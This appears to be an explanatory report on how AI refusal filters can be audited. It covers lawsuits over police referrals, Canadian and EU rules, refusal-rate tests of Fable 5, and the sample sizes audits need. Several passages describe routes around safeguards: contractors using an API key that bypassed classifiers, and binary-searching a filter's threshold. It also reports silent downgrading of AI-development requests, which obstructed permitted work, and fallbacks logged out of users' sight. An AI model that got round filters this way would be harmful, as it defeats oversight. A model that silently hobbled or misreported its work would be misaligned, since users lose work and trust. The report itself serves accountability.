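Seven families of Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI in spring 2026 (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Teachers, students and a principal filed more suits in California on 2 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (Global News) puts the total at 37 claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

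The province itself sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. Its complaint states that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". It also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that this claim relies on the people who spoke to the Journal. No court had tested the allegations when the province filed. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, so a judge could influence the referral threshold.

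Canada's federal government is taking a more general approach with *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced in June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

That wording is looser than OpenAI's because it requires only a reasonable suspicion of a risk, and the risk need not be imminent. A reviewer who doubted that the Tumbler Ridge user would act soon could still have had grounds to report her. But the section provides for guidelines on when a company "should" report and does not itself create a duty to report. Like OpenAI's policy, it covers only harm to others. A separate part of the bill requires chatbot companies to have measures for intervening in a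 crisis. paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes these measures as covering self-harm and suicide as well as violence.

The bill does not require companies to search their services for harmful content, and the Commission must consider privacy and freedom of expression. *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an opinion article from a Canadian advocacy group in The Epoch Times, argues that companies will over-report anyway, because their obligations are unclear and penalties can reach 3% of global revenue. By contrast, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

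The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government tabled a statement on how it affects constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. If the bill passes, the Commission will have to write the guidelines, including on how much evidence counts as reasonable grounds when a company has only a conversation.

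## Checking refusal numbers against stated intent

Readers of OpenAI's count of police referrals could not tell how many were justified. Refusal figures are also hard to check, partly because "checking" a filter can mean three different things, each needing different evidence.

| Audit question | Evidence needed | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the live setting the one the organisation chose? | The approved setting, and records of what ran on which traffic | The company, or an auditor with access to its systems |
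| Does that setting produce the error rates claimed? | Labelled samples of blocked and allowed requests, and test attacks | The company for real traffic; outsiders for requests they send themselves |
| Do those error rates meet the stated tolerance? | A tolerance definite enough to fail, and a harm scenario that connects it to the error rates | Anyone, if the company publishes both |

A filter can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers did well in tests in 2025, but for eleven months they did not run on contractors' traffic.

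The Next Web describes another gap on the same platforms, which Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, that route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking answers. Mowshowitz now thinks that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them instead of finding a jailbreak.

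A developer could look for gaps in filtering by sending a few known harmful requests every day through each route that customers, contractors and staff use. If the model answered one, staff would know within a day that the filter was off.

### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, anyone with access to Fable 5 could measure how often it blocked questions, though outsiders can't see Anthropic's settings. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous study, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for AI models. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, sent each one separately, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

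| Subject | Questions blocked | True block rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The right-hand column gives 95% confidence intervals, which treat the questions as a random sample of their subject. If the true block rate for high-school biology were 78%, a tester would still see 15 blocks out of 15 about one time in 40. The zeros are also uncertain. A filter that wrongly blocked 1 in 20 mathematics and philosophy questions would be far too strict for a public product, but it would still allow 45 in a row about 10% of the time.

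The study also reports that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear about 10% of the time even if the filter treated both alike.

The count of 43 could be too low. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. The tester counted error messages, so if Opus 4.8 answered any of the flagged questions, the tester would have left them out of the count and credited the answers to Fable 5.

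Whether these blocks were mistakes depends on what the audit is checking. The tester called the biology blocks false positives, including one on a question about natural selection in giraffes. But Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology at launch, so these blocks are better evidence that the live setting matched its decision. The chemistry results are harder to explain by that decision. One blocked question was about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components, which has no obvious connection to biology or weapons.

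Firms that rank AI models ran into the same filter. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and published two scores for each test: one with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, and one counting every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
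|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the questions, because a refusal lowers the score only on questions that Opus 4.8 had answered correctly. The overall index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks were in the flagged subjects.

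Vals AI's cybersecurity result seems to contradict the anonymous study, in which none of the 15 computer security questions were blocked. The study suggests the filter may react to code and practical tasks rather than concepts, which would explain both results. A tester could therefore report a cybersecurity refusal rate near 0% or near 100%, depending on the questions.

Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, which helps it look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, an independent tester that relies on secret test questions, declined to run its verified tests under that condition.

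### How 36% and less than 5% can both be true

Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is far below the study's 36%, mainly because the mix of questions was different. Half the study's questions came from the four subjects in which Fable 5 blocked anything, and the model blocked 43 of those 60, or 72%. If 4% of ordinary sessions contained exactly one question like these and the rest contained none, the same filter would trigger in about 2.9% of sessions, leaving some room under 5% for the other filters.

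Outsiders can't confirm the 5%, because only Anthropic has a sample of its real sessions. They could check it approximately if Anthropic published the share of sessions in each subject. A tester could then measure the block rate for each subject, multiply it by that share, add up the results and compare the total with Anthropic's average.

Any such comparison also needs a date, because Anthropic can retune the filter without changing the model's name, as it did for biology in August. Someone who repeated the anonymous study now would probably find far fewer biology blocks, but that would not make the June result wrong.

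### The safeguard that users could not see

All of these tests depended on blocks that left a visible trace, but at launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard that left none. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says the affected tasks included training competing language models and debugging AI code. Researchers objected that they were paying for a model that did not do what they expected, and that they had no way of knowing why.

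Anthropic ended the secrecy a day after launch but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic originally argued that "a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and work around", so it could target the safeguard more narrowly, according to a statement quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The reasoning is that an attacker learns from each visible block. Suppose an attacker can reword a request in small steps from obviously harmful to obviously innocent, and the filter blocks everything beyond some point. By trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the attacker can locate that point to within a thousandth of the range in ten attempts. The developer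 then needs a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests.

This is a drawback of visible blocks, but hiding them removes evidence that outsiders use. If Anthropic had hidden the biology fallback as well, the anonymous tester would have recorded 0 blocks out of 120, because Opus 4.8 answered every question. Benchmark firms would have published a blend of two models' scores as Fable 5's own. Users would have reported fewer false positives, since they would often have seen only a slightly worse answer.

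Anthropic could have kept the safeguard hidden from users and let an outside auditor count how often it triggered. That would have preserved the narrower targeting and allowed a check on its error rates. But it would not have helped a researcher who unknowingly relied on a weaker model's answer.

### How many test requests a check needs

Fable 5's biology filter was easy to test in June because it blocked so much. A low refusal rate takes a far larger sample. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about this many requests:

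n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Anthropic's January 2026 weapons filter flagged 0.05% of live queries. To check that figure to within 0.01 percentage points, a tester would need to send about 192,000 harmless requests and should expect about 96 refusals. A tester who sent only 120 requests would have a 94% chance of seeing no refusals.

The 192,000 requests would also have to resemble real traffic. An outsider could use a public collection such as WildChat, but it may contain too few of the biology and security questions that cause most blocks. Anthropic could run the check on its own logs, with an auditor choosing and relabelling the sample.

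Showing that a filter rarely misses takes fewer requests, but they must all be harmful. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, the chance that it catches n in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So if a filter blocks all of about 300 harmful requests, a tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. If one gets through, the tester needs a total of about 473 for the same confidence.

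Like the earlier statistical guarantees, this one applies only to requests similar to those in the sample. If 10% of harmful requests use a disguise the tester has never seen, and the filter misses 90% of those, its overall miss rate is at least 9%, even if it blocked all 300 test requests.

Some useful checks need much less testing. A hundred suitable requests would usually be enough to tell whether Anthropic's revised biology filter, which "generally" triggers on dual-use and harmful content, catches 90% or 99.5% of that content. If the filter catches 99.5%, it has less than a 1% chance of missing more than three of the hundred requests. If it catches 90%, it has less than a 1% chance of missing three or fewer. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals, could probably supply the requests.

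An ordinary outsider would struggle to run this test, because someone who sends a hundred weapons questions looks like an attacker. In a two-day trial, OpenAI's reviewers banned every active member of the company's own red team. Testers therefore need the developer's permission to measure how often harmful requests get through, while anyone can measure over-refusal with exam questions. This is probably one reason the public evidence about Fable 5's biology filter is mostly about harmless questions being blocked.

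### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires social media companies to publish error rates. Online services must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms and search engines twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Article 15 requires "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation.

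The law does not define accuracy precisely enough to compare companies. Tech Policy Press found that TikTok used the proportion of videos and ads it reinstated after an appeal as its error rate. X reported how often it overturned suspensions of all kinds, including those decided by people. TikTok's method, like YouTube's reinstatement figures, leaves out mistakes nobody appealed.

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". Its author, Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design company Canva, separates counts of what a system did, such as removals and appeals, from measures of whether it was right, such as precision and recall. Measuring precision and recall requires a person to judge a sample of posts, and the DSA requires companies to report neither. Davy traces the problem to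 a 2020 consultation in which the Commission asked companies what their voluntary reports already contained. The final legal requirements closely resemble what those reports contained, and they are slow to change because they are written into the law.

Since early 2026, companies have had to use a common template for their transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The template uses the same categories as an EU database of individual moderation decisions, so officials can compare a platform's totals with its records. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes a similar check for Instagram, using more than 32 million decisions from May 2025. It looks for contradictions within a report, between different kinds of report, and between reporting periods. These checks can expose record-keeping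 errors, but they would miss a harmless post that Instagram wrongly removed and consistently recorded as a violation.

### What the first independent audits checked

The DSA requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year so that their figures can be verified. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics had long dismissed companies' transparency reports as public relations. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reviews most of the first audit reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024, and is disappointed by them.

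Some of the work checked whether the live setting matched the declared one. The accounting firm EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommendation system and found that its main parameters matched YouTube's public description. An auditor could check a filter's cutoff against its declared value in the same way.

The audits were much weaker at checking whether the systems worked. Holznagel found no sign of broad testing. Facebook must confirm that it has received a user's report of illegal content, and EY described checking this by inspecting "a submission". EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated, so their audits can't confirm an error rate.

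They also rarely questioned the standard. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's own definitions of the law's vague terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook takes this to mean at least seven violations in a year. Because EY accepted that number, it could establish only that Facebook followed its own rule. Similarly, an auditor who let an AI developer define "robust" could establish only that the developer's model met the developer's own definition.

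EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, citing ongoing investigations by the European Commission. Holznagel sees no legal basis for this and points out that audits matter most for these duties. FTI Consulting assessed X's risk management in its audit despite an open investigation, and reported shortcomings.

In the second year, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), which is one of the auditors. The platforms may have improved, but auditors would also find few failures if they tested very little.

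These rules now apply to AI models, though how far is unclear. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, such as blocking illegal web addresses in search. Anthropic treats other parts of the service as outside the law's scope, and says the official template does not always suit a service like Claude.

OpenAI faces stricter duties because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the law's top tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI will then need yearly audits as well. Whether those audits cover the biology monitor or the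 referral threshold probably depends on how much of ChatGPT the Commission treats as a search engine.

### What the rules for AI developers require

The rules for AI developers rely mostly on thresholds the developers set themselves, and none of the three below requires a particular catch rate or refusal rate.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Define when a risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
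| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer must describe its use of outside assessors, but no audit is required |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish Risk Reports every three to six months | Outside review in narrow circumstances, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |

The EU code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write down risk acceptance criteria, which is close to stating a risk tolerance. The criteria must be measurable, but the code bases them mainly on tiers of model capability. A developer could add a criterion such as blocking 99% of harmful biology requests, but the code does not require this.

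The earlier examples used the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law. The law requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risk, but it lets them choose the thresholds. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could be fined for publishing a false catch rate. A claim that a filter is "robust" would be hard to prove false, so a cautious company might publish fewer numbers.

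Unsurprisingly, these rules resemble company policies. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and is so heavily redacted in its public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model could therefore be very dangerous in biology and never trigger a mandatory review. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the right people approved a filter without finding out whether the filter works.

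Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". For the August Risk Report, Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it look for omissions in the draft. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", according to The Next Web. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. This is useful, but Anthropic trained the model and chose what it could read.

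### Can an auditor check a secret cutoff?

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a filter secret. If a company published a catch rate of 99% for questions about viruses and 80% for questions about toxins, an attacker would know to start with toxins. Copies of the classifier or its test questions would help even more, because the attacker could practise evading the filter without risking the loss of an account.

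The cutoff itself is probably less sensitive. Knowing that a filter blocks at 0.62 doesn't much help an attacker who can't see the scores, or an outsider unless the scores are calibrated. Overall error rates are more informative and don't seem very dangerous to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both published catch rates for their biology filters in 2025. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to withhold the details than to withhold every number.

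A confidential audit can cover the details. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR (2026) then published its findings, including an account of what Anthropic had removed from the public version. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that the public could not and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence. Neither review was about refusal filters, but the same arrangement could work for them.

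The DSA takes a similar approach to secrecy. Holznagel notes that a company may remove sensitive details from the published audit report, but that the auditor must still do the work.

For a refusal filter, the auditor could compare the live cutoff with the approved one on every route into the model, relabel a random sample of blocked and allowed requests, and run attacks the developer has not seen. The public version could then state the refusal rate, a range for the catch rate, and whether both met limits the developer had set beforehand, without revealing the cutoff or the attacks.

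Confidentiality makes it harder to tell whether the auditor did a good job, so the choice of auditor matters more. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires the Trust to approve whoever is chosen. The DSA lets platforms choose their own auditors, within rules on independence, and some results from the first round of audits were cautious.

The published result also has to be detailed enough to be useful. The US government tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards privately, and the public learned only, through Anthropic, that the testers found them "extraordinarily strong". Readers would have learned much more from a catch rate, even a rounded one.

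An audit can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within a month of launch and its biology classifier within two, so a yearly audit could describe a filter that is no longer in use. The developer could rerun the auditor's sealed test set after each significant change and publish the new error rates next to the old ones. It would have to replace the questions regularly, because a filter retrained on a familiar test can score higher without getting better at stopping new attacks.
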